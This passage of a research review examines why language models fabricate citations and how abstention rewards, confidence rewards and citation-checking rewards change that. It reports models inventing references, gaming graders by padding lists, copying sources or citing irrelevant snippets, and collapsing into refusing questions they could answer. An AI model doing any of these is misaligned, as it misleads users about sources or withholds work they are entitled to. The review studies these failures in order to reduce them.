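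The comparisons are more reliable than the rates themselves. Naser's matching was strict, and 58.3% of the citations that failed were probably real papers that narrowly missed the threshold. With a looser threshold, the models' failure rates fell from 11.4–56.8% to 9.3–23.8%. Some prompts also gave the models a list of real papers to choose from, which would lower the failure rate. The totals appear to include those choices, since the overall rate was only 41.7% even though the rates for both kinds of request from memory exceeded 50%.

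The models cited nothing in 3,030 answers to prompts that didn't ask for references, and Naser also concludes from this that fabrication happens only when a user asks for them. But those prompts included an instruction not to cite anything, so the result mostly shows that the models followed it.

Both audits fit the capacity view, because larger models can store more and well-covered fields offer more to learn from. They also fit the incentive explanation, because a large model working in a well-covered field more often has a real reference to give. A size trend therefore can't distinguish between the two explanations.

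### How well known a paper has to be

In *Dreaming Up Authors*, Zhong, Yirga and colleagues (2026) gave three models the titles and years of 9,108 papers and asked who wrote them. They scored each answer by dividing the number of correct names by the number of distinct names across the answer and the true author list. If a paper has three authors and the model gives one of them plus two wrong names, the score is one out of five, or 20%.

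All three models scored below 2% on papers with at most two citations. On papers with more than 4,096 citations, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1 scored about 64% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 83%. After adjusting for field, year, title length and number of authors, each doubling of a paper's citations cut the odds of an error by about a third. Citation counts only approximate how often a paper appears in training text, but Zhong and colleagues found that highly cited papers appeared more often in two public collections of it.

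Models learn the parts of a reference at different rates. *Hierarchical Memorization in Large Language Models* (2025) found that accuracy on titles and first authors improves steadily with citation count, while accuracy on co-authors and journal names stays near zero until a paper has about 1,000 citations. *Hallucinations in Bibliographic Recommendation* (2025) tested 100 references from GPT-4.1 and found nearly word-for-word recall above about the same citation count. Topaz and colleagues saw the resulting errors in their audit, where the journal was right in 97.1% of verifiable references but the author list in only 51.7%. When the author list was wrong, the model had usually given the correct first author and invented the rest.

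These results show where a model's knowledge ends, but not how the model would respond there if "I don't know" were an allowed answer, because Zhong and colleagues told the models to return only a list of names.

*Where Fake Citations Are Made* (Chen, Quan and colleagues, 2026) came closer to ordinary use by asking nine models for reading lists of 5, 10 or 15 references on each of 50 computer science topics. Accuracy was highest for the first two references on a list and dropped sharply after them. The base version of Qwen3-30B got 57% of titles right in lists of five and 33% in lists of fifteen. The post-trained version was almost as accurate, at 55% and 34%, which agrees with Naboulsi's finding that post-training mostly changes how often models cite.

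The models seem to start with the references they have learned best and continue until they reach the requested number. A capacity limit can explain why the later entries are worse, but not why the models don't stop early. They may continue because the instructions called for a fixed number.

### Stored facts that models fail to recall

A model that answers a question wrongly may never have learned the answer, or may have learned it and failed to recall it. Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, tried to separate these cases using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. To test whether a model had stored a fact, they gave it the article's text up to the point where the fact appears, then had it continue the text or answer a question about what came next. To test recall, they asked four questions without that text, two in each direction. For example, one might ask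 where the band Oasis played its first concert, and another might name the club and ask which band played its first concert there. A model passed only if it usually answered all four correctly.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro had stored 95% to 98% of the facts, but without written reasoning they failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them. The gap was larger for obscure facts. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of facts from the least-visited articles and 99.5% from the most-visited. It recalled 63.3% of the obscure facts it had stored and 84.6% of the popular ones.

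Reasoning before answering recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 3 couldn't otherwise recall. It produced correct answers for only 5% to 20% of the facts that the models hadn't stored, so it probably helps mainly by improving recall of stored facts.

This weakens the simplest capacity explanation, that the information isn't in the network. But Wikipedia is unusually well represented in training text, and even its least-visited articles may be better covered than a paper with three citations. Smaller models also stored much less. Google's Gemma 3 lacked 85% of the facts at 1 billion parameters and 23% at 27 billion.

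Zhong and colleagues tested references more directly by turning their questions into multiple choice. GPT-4o chose between the true author list and three false ones. In one version, the false lists were random researchers from the same field. In a harder version, each false list kept the first author and replaced one other name with someone who had published with the first author. The table converts their results to plain accuracy, so guessing would score 25%.

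| Citations | Score when naming authors unaided | Picks true list over random names | Picks true list over real collaborators |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–2 | 1% | 84% | 65% |
| 65–128 | 6% | 98% | 80% |
| 513–1,024 | 18% | 100% | 86% |
| More than 4,096 | 65% | 100% | 96% |

Zhong and colleagues conclude that the models mostly fail to retrieve what they have learned. The evidence does not establish this for obscure papers. Picking the right author list from four options takes two bits of information, far less than writing out the authors (the earlier storage example assumed 60 bits). A model that had learned only that one researcher works on the paper's topic could often pick the right list without having stored the paper's authors.

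The harder version also contains a clue to the answer. If a paper has authors A, B and C, the false lists might be A, B, D and A, E, C and A, F, C. The true list shares two names with every false list, whereas A, B, D shares only one with each of the other false lists. A model could therefore often find the answer by picking the list that overlaps most with the others, without knowing anything about the paper. This doesn't work for papers with one or two authors, so results for those papers alone would be more convincing.

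### When models can search

Providing information reduces fabrication, as we would expect if missing information is a cause. On the HalluHard benchmark described earlier, Claude Opus 4.5 hallucinated in about 60% of cases without web search and about 30% with it, according to The Decoder's *new benchmark shows ai models still hallucinate far too often*. Those figures cover all hallucinations, not only fabricated references, and newer models have come out since.

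Szeider asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to find 104 computer science papers from vague descriptions, such as "Grassi's paper on computer virus from 2025", and produce a complete reference for each.

| Method | Fully correct | Not found | Wrong details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 28.2% | 30.1% | 6.7% |
| Bibliographic database, model writes the reference | 47.1% | 1.3% | 0% |
| Bibliographic database, software copies the reference | 82.7% | 1.6% | 0% |

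Most of the remaining errors were incomplete references or different papers that fit the vague description. With a good database, the model stopped making up details. Both the capacity view and the incentive explanation predict this, the latter because the model had a real reference to give.

### Asking again

Researchers can test in several ways whether a model behaves differently with real references than with invented ones. Agrawal and colleagues introduced an early test in 2023 in *Do language models know when they're hallucinating references?* They repeatedly asked a model indirect questions about a reference, such as who wrote it, and compared the answers, rather than asking whether the reference was real. The answers should match if the model has learned the paper, but will often vary if it is guessing. According to Szeider, such checks reduced the false discovery rate (the share of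 accepted references that are fabricated) by 20% to 30%.

Repeating the original request also helps distinguish real references from fabricated ones. Naser ran each prompt three times and found that 88.9% of references that appeared at least twice were real, compared with 28.6% of those that appeared once. The prompts with lists of real papers may have inflated the 88.9% figure. *GhostCite* (2026) also found that real references recur more, averaging up to 0.58 on its measure of stability across runs, compared with at most 0.23 for fabricated ones.

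These results seem to conflict with Huang and colleagues' finding that post-trained models often repeat the same wrong answer to a factual question. The results may differ because a factual question calls for one specific answer, while a model asked for papers on a topic can invent a different title each time.

Asking models directly works much worse. In *GhostCite*, three Chinese models judged 50 valid and 50 invalid references and got 56, 48 and 47 out of 100 right, about what guessing would achieve. The model with 56, Baidu's ERNIE, rejected all the invalid references but also 44 of the 50 valid ones. The references came from published papers, so the test doesn't show how well a model can judge references it writes itself.

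Inconsistent answers to the same question can reveal a weak memory even if the model has no internal estimate of its own reliability. A die gives different numbers on repeated throws without containing any record that it is random. To use this evidence, a model or its developer would have to generate several answers and compare them.

### Reading the model's internal state

Naboulsi looked for a signal of fabrication inside Tülu 3 8B with a probe, a simple classifier that takes as input the numbers a network computes while processing text. Naboulsi scored the probe by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that it rates a randomly chosen fabricated citation as more likely to be fabricated than a randomly chosen real one. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1.

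Naboulsi first trained a probe on 4,026 true and false statements about general knowledge. It scored 0.947 on other statements of that kind but 0.434 on the model's citations. Probes trained on randomly shuffled labels scored from 0.398 to 0.625, so the citation result is indistinguishable from chance.

A probe trained on citations did much better. Naboulsi trained it on 2,294 citations, and it scored 0.886 on 2,293 others from different questions. If the probe's outputs for real and fabricated citations followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that caught 80% of the fabricated ones would also reject about 19% of the real ones. In the earlier example of a model with 600 real and 400 fabricated references, that would leave about 484 real and 80 fabricated, reducing the fabricated share from 40% to 14%.

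As Naboulsi points out, the result doesn't establish that the model contains knowledge of which citations are fabricated. The probe reads the model's internal state while the model processes the citation's text, so the probe may be detecting how fabricated citations look. Naser trained a classifier on only features of the citation text, such as the year and the number of authors, and it scored 0.876. Fabricated citations had fewer authors on average, and 5% included "et al.", compared with 22% of real ones. The two scores come from different citations, so their closeness proves little, but it does mean the probe needs to be compared with a text-only classifier on the same data.

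Naboulsi tested whether the probe was merely detecting difficult questions. A probe trained to predict difficulty scored only 0.522 at identifying fabricated citations. But Naboulsi measured difficulty crudely, by how often the base model cited anything in four answers to the question, which is a poor guide to whether the model had learned a particular paper. Naboulsi also had to use a compressed copy of the 8-billion-parameter model, and nobody has run the planned test on the 70-billion-parameter version.

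Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern in Qwen2.5-32B. Probes trained to detect errors in one part of a reference, such as the title, scored 0.81 to 0.92 on that part but only 0.46 to 0.59 on others. The model therefore may not have a single signal for invented references. The probes could also produce this pattern by detecting surface cues, since an odd title looks different from an odd list of authors.

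Intervening on small groups of neurons associated with errors also changed the model's behaviour. Switching off the group linked to titles raised title accuracy from 76.3% to 82.8%, while switching off random neurons lowered it to 59.9%. This is better evidence than a probe provides that something inside the model contributes to errors. But each test covered only about 100 references, so the improvement amounts to six or seven titles.

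A signal that exists before the model starts writing is the most useful for deciding whether to decline to give a reference. Zhong and colleagues found such a signal in two open models. They could predict how often a paper had been cited from a model's internal state just before it named the paper's first author. The prediction accounted for about 60% of the variation in citation counts (on a logarithmic scale), compared with 13% for a prediction from the title's text alone. Weakening this signal caused more errors on papers whose authors the model normally got right.

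The models therefore have at least a rough measure of how well known a paper is before they answer, and that measure affects what they write. A model could learn to decline when it is low. But these tests gave the model a real paper's title. Someone who asks for sources usually gives only a topic, and the model has to come up with the title itself.

### Declining the right requests

The results for Claude Opus 4.8 are a rough check on whether a model uses such signals well. If it had declined mainly when it would otherwise have fabricated, the references it did give should be unusually reliable. Topaz and colleagues found that 21.3% of them were fabricated, so 78.7% named a real paper. Claude Opus 4.6, which declined fewer than 3% of requests, named a real paper at least 77.6% of the time.

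Opus 4.8 therefore declined half the requests without giving clearly more reliable references in the rest. Either it had learned fewer of the relevant papers than Opus 4.6, or it declined many requests that it could have answered correctly. The comparison can't show which, because it involves two different models.

A cleaner experiment would separately control what the model knows and how it is graded. Researchers could train a model on a library of invented papers, as Allen-Zhu and Li did with invented biographies, so that they knew exactly which references it had seen and how often. They could then train two copies that start with the same knowledge, one with a grader that never checks references and the other with a grader that checks every one, penalises fabrications and gives some credit for declining.

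The test would use papers that neither copy had been graded on. If the second copy declined to give a reference when it hadn't learned the paper, but still cited the papers it had learned, the model had the signal it needed and the grading determined whether it used it. If the second copy kept inventing references, or declined just as often for papers it had learned well, the capacity view would be right that models can't tell which papers they have learned.

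## What happens when training rewards abstention

If models guess because their scoring rewards it, changing the scoring should make them guess less. Researchers have tested this mainly on short factual questions, and wrong answers fell sharply. The models also gave fewer right answers, and a few stopped answering altogether.

### A score with three values

Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained the models in *TruthRL* by scoring correct answers +1, abstentions 0 and wrong answers −1. As in Olmo 3's training, the adjustment for each answer depends on the difference between its score and its group's average, but TruthRL also divides that difference by the group's standard deviation.

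Suppose a group contains one "I don't know" and one wrong answer:

| Answer | Right-or-wrong score | Adjustment | Three-way score | Adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I don't know" | 0 | 0 | 0 | +1 |
| Wrong answer | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 |

Right-or-wrong scoring gives a wrong answer and an abstention the same score, so the model learns nothing from comparing them. TruthRL's right-or-wrong version gives both −1, with the same result. Three-way scoring gives the wrong answer −1 and the abstention 0. The average is then −0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.5, so training favors the abstention.

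Training doesn't always make abstention more likely. If a group has two correct answers, one wrong answer and one "I don't know", the average reward is 0.25, and the abstention's reward of 0 falls below it. Abstention becomes more likely only when wrong answers outnumber right ones, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 50%.

Wei and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B on CRAG, a set of factual questions, and tested them on CRAG and three other sets. The table gives averages over all four sets without retrieval, the condition closest to citing from memory. R-Tuning is supervised fine-tuning in which the example answer is "I don't know" whenever the model failed a question in 256 attempts.

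| Training | Llama right | Llama wrong | Llama no answer | Qwen right | Qwen wrong | Qwen no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 22.7% | 61.4% | 15.9% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 24.8% | 75.2% | 0% | 21.3% | 78.7% | 0% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 9.8% | 11.3% | 78.9% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0% | 28.6% | 70.6% | 0.8% |
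| Three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 18.6% | 12.9% | 68.5% |

Compared with right-or-wrong training, the three-way reward lowered Llama's accuracy by 5.7 points and its error rate by 42.8 points. It lowered Qwen's accuracy by 10.0 points and its error rate by 57.7 points.

The models were selective about which questions they declined. If the Llama model trained on right-or-wrong scores had declined 48.5% of questions at random, its accuracy would have dropped to about 19% instead of 31%. This is evidence that models can tell what they have learned, at least for trivia.

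After three-way training, Llama still answered many questions it should have declined. On MuSiQue, whose questions take several steps to answer, it got 8.2% right and 16.0% wrong, so it would have scored higher by declining every question.

Training with the reward also carried over to other tasks better than training on example answers did. On the school maths problems in GSM8K, the R-Tuning model declined to answer 91.3% of questions and got 2.4% right. The model trained with the three-way reward declined 2.7% and got 84.6% right, slightly more than before training.

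### How much abstention a reward buys

Wei and colleagues also varied the score for abstaining while keeping +1 and −1 for right and wrong answers. These results are for Llama on CRAG with retrieval:

| Score for abstaining | Chance of being right at which answering pays | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| +0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

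The model abstained more as the reward for abstaining increased. Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 removed about seven wrong answers for each right answer lost, but raising it from 0 to +0.5 removed fewer than one. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) likewise found that the size of the abstention reward controls this trade-off between avoiding wrong answers and keeping right ones, and that larger models can reduce errors with less loss of accuracy.

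These experiments show that incentives can change how often a model guesses, but not that incentives caused the guessing. Before Wei and colleagues trained it, Llama already answered most of the questions it couldn't get right. It might have picked up that habit from example answers, and a penalty would weaken the habit wherever it came from.

The right-or-wrong condition is better evidence about where guessing comes from. It removed nearly all the abstentions the two models started with, and their errors rose by about 10 points, so this kind of scoring can produce guessing. The result doesn't show how much of the guessing in commercial chatbots comes from such scoring, because their developers also use example answers and preference training.

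### Models that stop answering

*KARL* (Gao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used the three-way reward to train Llama on NaturalQuestions, a set of questions that people typed into Google. In the runs with the smallest batches, the model soon abstained on every question. Every response in a group then earned the same reward, so training couldn't undo the damage.

Gao and colleagues traced the collapse into abstention to the start of training, when far more groups of responses mix abstentions with wrong answers than with right ones. Nearly every update that affects abstention therefore makes it more likely, and the model learns to abstain before it learns which questions it can answer.

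Their remedy, KARL, changes the score for abstaining according to the group. Abstaining scores −1, the same as a wrong answer, if at least one answer in the group is right, and +1 if none is. Training has two stages. In the first, half the questions use an ordinary right-or-wrong reward, which gives the model no reason to abstain while it is still improving. In the second, every question uses the new score.

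| Training | Llama right | Llama wrong | Llama no answer | Qwen right | Qwen wrong | Qwen no answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 38.7% | 55.3% | 6.0% | 23.0% | 44.5% | 32.5% |
| Right-or-wrong reward | 56.3% | 43.7% | 0% | 37.0% | 63.0% | 0% |
| Three-way reward | 34.9% | 11.5% | 53.6% | 11.9% | 5.1% | 83.0% |
| KARL | 42.7% | 16.7% | 40.6% | 26.3% | 24.2% | 49.5% |

Compared with the original models, KARL reduces errors without sacrificing accuracy, as Gao and colleagues say. But right-or-wrong training made Llama 13.6 points more accurate than KARL did, and Qwen 10.7 points. KARL isn't clearly better than the three-way reward either. With one point off for each wrong answer, it scores higher on Llama (26.0 to 23.4) but lower on Qwen (2.1 to 6.8). One likely reason is that KARL treats a question as known if at least one sampled answer is right, so it discourages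 abstention even when most attempts fail.

A variant of KARL confirmed Goldberg's point that reinforcement learning can't reward an answer the model never gives. When the first stage used only the right-or-wrong reward, Llama stopped abstaining entirely. The second stage then had no abstentions to reward, and the finished model still answered every question, 44.5% of them wrongly.

Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *TIAR*, try to adapt the reward to each question's difficulty. They calculate p, the share of attempted answers in a group that are right, and add 1 − 2p to the adjustment for abstaining. If one attempt in four is right, abstention gets an extra 0.5, and if three in four are right, it loses 0.5. They add this term after the usual averaging, because changing the score itself would raise the group average on hard questions and weaken the reward for the rare correct answer.

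In a single training run with Llama, TIAR did better than the plain three-way reward on 17 of 31 sets of questions, little more than expected by chance, and average accuracy was almost identical (72.6% against 72.7%). The small effect isn't surprising, since 1 − 2p is positive exactly when wrong answers outnumber right ones. TIAR therefore pushes the model in the same direction as the three-way reward, but more strongly when the group has many more answers of one kind than the other.

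### Why the collapse is hard to reverse

Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026) showed in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* that a model can learn to abstain even on questions it can answer correctly. They trained a small Qwen model on a mix of easy and hard questions, chosen so that answering all of them would lose points. On the 500 easy questions they tracked, the median probability that the model would answer fell from 1.000 to 0.008 or less within ten training steps. When they forced it to answer, it was still right at least 94% of the time.

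When Che and colleagues removed the reward signal from the hard questions alone, the model kept answering the easy ones. Its decisions about whether to answer depend on shared parts of the network, so training it to abstain on hard questions had also made it more likely to abstain on the rest.

Developers often add a penalty for drifting away from the original model, but its pull back toward answering weakens as the model answers less often. If a model answers with probability a, the reward and the penalty both affect that decision in proportion to a(1 − a), which is 0.25 when a is 0.5 and about 0.001 when a is 0.001. Meanwhile, the model's average score rises from below zero to zero, which looks like progress on a chart.

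Harsher penalties may not work as intended either. If a group of eight responses contains seven abstentions and one wrong answer, dividing by the standard deviation gives the wrong answer an adjustment of −2.65 whether the penalty was 1 or 9. A developer who set the penalty at 9 so that the model would answer only when 90% sure would then be training it towards a 50% threshold.

Che and colleagues think TruthRL and TIAR avoided collapse partly because answering every question probably didn't lose points overall on their training questions. The published figures fit this explanation. Before training, Llama got about as many CRAG questions right as wrong, but on NaturalQuestions, where Gao and colleagues saw the collapse, it got 38.7% right and 55.3% wrong.

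### Rewarding honest confidence

Che and colleagues instead recommend making the model answer every question during training and report its confidence. The developer then chooses a threshold and withholds answers with confidence below it. This way, the model can't learn to abstain too often, and the developer can change the threshold without retraining.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) had already trained a model to state its confidence. The reward gives one point for a right answer and subtracts the squared gap between the model's stated confidence and the outcome. The Decision Index from Artificial Analysis uses the same formula on a different scale.

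The reward must include a point for a right answer, because a model rewarded only for accurate confidence could earn a perfect score by giving a deliberately wrong answer and reporting zero confidence.

Researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on questions with background paragraphs, some of which lacked the information needed to answer. Calibration error is the average gap between a model's stated confidence and its accuracy.

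| Reward | Accuracy, same kind of question | Calibration error | Accuracy, six other tests | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right-or-wrong | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| With confidence | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

Rewarding honest confidence lowered accuracy by less than one point here, far less than the three-way reward did in the other experiments. The comparison somewhat understates the loss, because the model still answered every question, and a developer who withheld low-confidence answers would lose some correct ones. The larger problem for references is the error of 0.21 on unfamiliar tests. A model whose confidence is off by 21 points on average would often put a fabricated reference above the threshold or a real one below it. *RL-ARC* (2026) builds on the same reward by also using the confidence a model expresses in its reasoning.

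### From single answers to reading lists

No published experiment appears to have counted fabricated references before and after training that rewards abstention. The best evidence that the benefit might carry over comes from KARL's results on biomedical questions, which its training didn't cover. Llama's wrong answers fell from 43.9% to 9.5%, while its right answers rose slightly, from 55.8% to 57.7%. But these were short questions with one answer each.

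Models can cite less when abstaining is acceptable. In Naboulsi's experiment, instructing models in the prompt to admit uncertainty cut the share of answers with any citation from 67.7% to 31.9%. The experiment did not change the training reward.

A model writing a reading list can also leave out a doubtful item without mentioning it, which it can't do when answering a trivia question. Whether training encourages this depends on how the grader scores the list. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) scores long answers claim by claim, giving 1 point for each correct claim and subtracting a fixed amount for every claim, right or wrong. If references were scored this way with a deduction of 0.3, a paper the model is 95% sure of would add 0.65 points on average, and a guess with a 10% chance of being right would lose 0.2. A model that knew only three papers would score best by listing those three,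 even if the user asked for five.

Scoring the whole list at once instead favors very short lists. If the model earns a point only when every reference is real, a list of five references that are each 95% likely to be real earns the point 77% of the time, while a list with one such reference earns it 95% of the time.

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *From Refuse to Richness*, observed this in long factual answers. They rewarded models only when every sentence had support, either in a supplied document or in general knowledge. They also wrote a checklist for each question of the points a good answer should cover, and tried rewarding coverage of the checklist alone and a mixture of the two with a small bonus for relevance. The results for Qwen3-4B were:

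| Reward | Answers with every sentence supported | Checklist coverage | Claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 21.4% | 0.459 | 16.0 |
| Support only | 41.2% | 0.334 | 11.7 |
| Checklist only | 9.7% | 0.546 | 36.0 |
| Support, checklist and relevance | 27.3% | 0.499 | 24.9 |

Rewarding support alone nearly doubled the share of fully supported answers, but the answers contained less information and left out more of what the question called for. In a second model, based on Llama, the number of claims fell from 19.4 to 8.6.

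The checklist-only row is a useful test of the incentive explanation because the researchers set the reward themselves. When they rewarded content without checking it, the model made more than twice as many claims, and far fewer of its answers were free of unsupported ones. The share of claims with support changed much less, so the answers got worse mostly because they contained more claims. Post-training had much the same effect on references in Naboulsi's study.

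One test asked the models for biographies without giving them any documents, which makes it the closest of the tests to citing from memory. Whichever reward the models were trained with, almost none of their answers were fully supported. The researchers attribute this to what the models had learned about the people, which training on rewards didn't change.

Rewarding coverage as well as support keeps answers useful, but if a checklist for a reading list required more sources than the model knew, it would restore the incentive to invent the rest. The grader would also have to check relevance. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025), a model rewarded only for factual precision drifted towards less relevant facts, and judges preferred its answers to the original model's only 43.5% of the time. A model rewarded only for real references could pad its lists with famous papers, whether or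 not they were relevant.

A model has options between giving a full reference and leaving it out. *When Should LLMs Be Less Specific?* (2026) proposes making uncertain claims vaguer instead of deleting them. A model could name a researcher who works on the subject without inventing a title, which would at least give the user somewhere to start looking. For models that can search, *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) combines a reward for abstaining with a reward for citing the right retrieved documents.

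Training on obscure references would also carry a high risk of collapse. Almost every guess would be wrong, so answering every request would lose points. Che and colleagues saw models under this condition abstain on questions they could answer. A developer would need to mix in plenty of well-known papers and check that the model still cited them. This failure would be easy to miss in a reading list, because a user who receives three real papers can't tell that the model could have cited a fourth.

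## What happens when training checks citations against sources

Most of the abstention rewards relied on questions with an answer key, which a request for papers doesn't have. Several teams have instead added source checks to training, mostly for models that search while they answer.

### Three checks

| Check | What it takes | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source exist? | A search of databases or the web | Real works that have nothing to do with the claim |
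| Did the model retrieve it? | A comparison with the log of the model's searches | Retrieved documents that don't support the claim |
| Does it support the claim? | A judge that reads the source beside the claim | Whatever the judge gets wrong |

Checking whether a cited source appears in the model's search log usually takes less work than checking whether the source exists. It is also stricter, because it accepts only documents the model retrieved, which must exist. But it is useless for a model that answers from memory. Checking whether the source supports the claim takes the most work, because a person or a program has to read the source.

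In early systems, people checked the citations against the sources. OpenAI's WebGPT (2021) browsed the web and collected quotations for its answers, and people preferred those answers to ones written by human demonstrators 56% of the time. DeepMind's GopherCite (2022) had to back each answer with a quotation. Raters found its answers plausible and supported for 80% of a set of factual questions and 67% of a set of requests for explanations. When it declined to answer the third of questions it was least sure about, those figures rose to 90% and 80%.

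In *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards* (2024), Chengyu Huang and colleagues replaced the raters with automatic scores for correctness, citation recall and citation precision. A Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters trained on these scores did better than GPT-3.5. The starting point was low, though, since even the best systems on ALCE, a benchmark for answers with citations, fully supported only about half of their answers, according to Szeider.

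### How DR Tulu's citation reward works

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to search the web and scientific literature and write long reports. Each search returns text snippets with identifiers, and the model marks each claim in its report with the identifier of the snippet it relies on.

Most of the reward comes from an automated judge with a rubric for each question. A separate citation reward combines all three checks. It starts with V, the share of cited identifiers that match a snippet in the store of retrieved text. A judge then gives each claim two scores:

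- **Recall (r)** is 1 if the cited text fully supports the claim, 0.5 if it partly does and 0 if it doesn't.
- **Precision (p)** is 1 if the cited text is relevant to the claim and 0 if it isn't.

A claim without a citation gets a precision of 1. Its recall is 0 if the judge thinks it needed a citation and 1 if not. The two scores are then combined:

F = 2rp / (r + p), or 0 if both are 0

citation reward = 0.6 × (average F over all claims) + 0.4 × V

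Suppose a report makes three claims. The first claim's snippet fully supports it, so its F is 1. The second claim's snippet is relevant but only partly supports it, so its F is 2 × 0.5 × 1 / 1.5, or 0.67. The model found nothing to support the third claim, so the reward depends on how the model handles that claim.

| Third claim | V | Average F | Citation reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cites an invented identifier | 0.67 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
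| Has no citation but needs one | 1 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Cites a real but irrelevant snippet | 1 | 0.56 | 0.73 |
| Cites a snippet that partly supports it | 1 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Is left out of the report | 1 | 0.83 | 0.90 |

Inventing a source is now the worst option, and dropping the claim is the best. But citing an irrelevant snippet scores the same as citing nothing, so adding the snippet doesn't lower the model's score. If the judge mistakes it for partial support, the score rises by 0.14.

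DR Tulu's training also included a small reward for format, and 30% of it was given for including at least one citation, whether or not the citation was valid. This is the kind of unchecked bonus described in the incentive explanation. It probably did little harm here, because the model soon earned the full format reward on nearly every answer, and training makes no adjustment when answers score equally.

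### What the training achieved

The table gives results on ScholarQA-CS2, a set of questions about scientific literature. Citation precision and recall are the benchmark's own measures, scored by a different judge from the one used in training.

| Stage | Citation precision | Citation recall |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B with the same search tools | 53.7% | 40.3% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 65.3% | 51.6% |
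| After reinforcement learning | 90.5% | 71.6% |

OpenAI's much larger research agent scored 77.4% and 43.1%. Post-training made citations much more common but not more accurate in the models Naboulsi studied, whereas here accuracy also rose substantially.

It is unclear how much of this came from the citation reward. Shao and colleagues switched it off after 650 of the 4,000 training steps because it had stopped improving and the calls to the judge were slowing training dramatically. In a side experiment, they continued training from step 650 to step 1,300 with and without the citation reward. The average score across four benchmarks was 60.6 with it and 61.2 without, and on ScholarQA-CS2 the scores were 86.4 and 86.7. They conclude that the rubrics drove the overall gains.

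That comparison can't show what the reward did in the first 650 steps, because both copies trained with it during those steps. In the main run, citation quality later declined, and the researchers switched the reward back on for the last 650 steps. A model may therefore keep citing well for a while after the check is removed, but not indefinitely.

A judge with no more knowledge than the model it grades can still be useful when it can read the source. DR Tulu was trained from Qwen3-8B. When Qwen3-8B also did all the judging and wrote the rubrics, 1,000 steps of training raised the average score by 4.4 points, compared with 5.7 points when GPT models were the judges.

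### A penalty for sources the model never retrieved

In *HERALD*, Liu, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested rewards before using them in training. They took finished answers from a model with search, changed only the citations or the search record, and compared the scores before and after the change. A reward based only on the final answer never penalised an invented source, so the altered answer always scored at least as high as the original.

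A more elaborate reward, with several penalties for bad citations, did not score the invented source higher on any of 593 questions. But for 6.7% of them, it gave at least as high a score when the answer cited a real document that the model had never retrieved. The existing penalty for this was only about 0.08 points. Increasing it by 1.2 points eliminated the problem in this test.

Adding still more penalties raised the share of altered answers that scored at least as well as the originals to 3.4%, because changing the citation sometimes removed a different penalty.

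Liu and colleagues then trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, one with each version of the penalty. Averaged over three sets of questions, the stronger penalty raised citation precision by 2.0 percentage points and the recall of supporting documents by 1.5. But it didn't reduce how often the model cited documents it hadn't retrieved, which was the behaviour it was meant to reduce.

The likely reason is that the model seldom did this. Only 18 of 58,368 training answers triggered the penalty, about one in 3,200. With so few examples and one training run per reward, the small gains could easily be variation between runs. A check can teach a model only about mistakes it makes during training, so a developer who wants to discourage fabrication needs prompts that provoke it.

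### Choosing a paper instead of writing a reference

A developer can also design the task so that the model cannot invent a reference. In *ATTRICITE*, Choi, Guo and colleagues (2026) gave a model passages from computer science papers with one citation removed. The model searched Semantic Scholar, a database of papers, and had to select one of the results. It earned 1 point if it picked the paper originally cited and 0 otherwise.

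After training on 350 passages, a 4-billion-parameter model found the author's paper 59.8% of the time on new passages, up from 49.4%. Submitting the top search result for the passage's first eight substantive words scored 35.5%. Gemma 4, a 31-billion-parameter model without this training, scored 72.0%, so using a larger model helped more than training with the reward did.

The model can't fabricate a reference in this set-up, but it can still cite the wrong paper. Declining and choosing wrongly both earn 0, so the model has no incentive to decline when no paper fits. This is right-or-wrong scoring again, and it will probably produce unsupported citations instead of fabricated ones. Some choices scored as wrong may also be good, since more than one paper can support a claim and authors don't always cite the best one.

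Other recent rewards check how citations connect to the rest of the output. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* (2026), which studies models that write peer reviews, gives +1 if the in-text citations exactly match the reference list and −1 otherwise. Simple code can apply this rule, whereas the automated judges that Hou and colleagues tested didn't reliably penalise such mismatches. *Chaining the Evidence* (2026) breaks a question into a series of facts and gives credit only for those that the cited pages support and that connect to the final answer.

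### Passing the check without supporting the claim

Models can satisfy a citation check in ways that don't help the reader. They can copy their sources word for word, much as Bing Chat tended to. Shao and colleagues give this copying as an example of behaviour their rubrics can catch, because the judge adds new criteria during training when it detects answers exploiting the old ones. Models can also attach the same few sources to everything. *InternReviewer & InternAdvocate* penalises answers with more than 3.5 citations per source.

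A citation check can miss invented claims if it defines support loosely. The instructions for a judge in *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) count a citation as relevant if the source supports "some key points" of the statement, so a statement with one supported point and two invented ones could pass.

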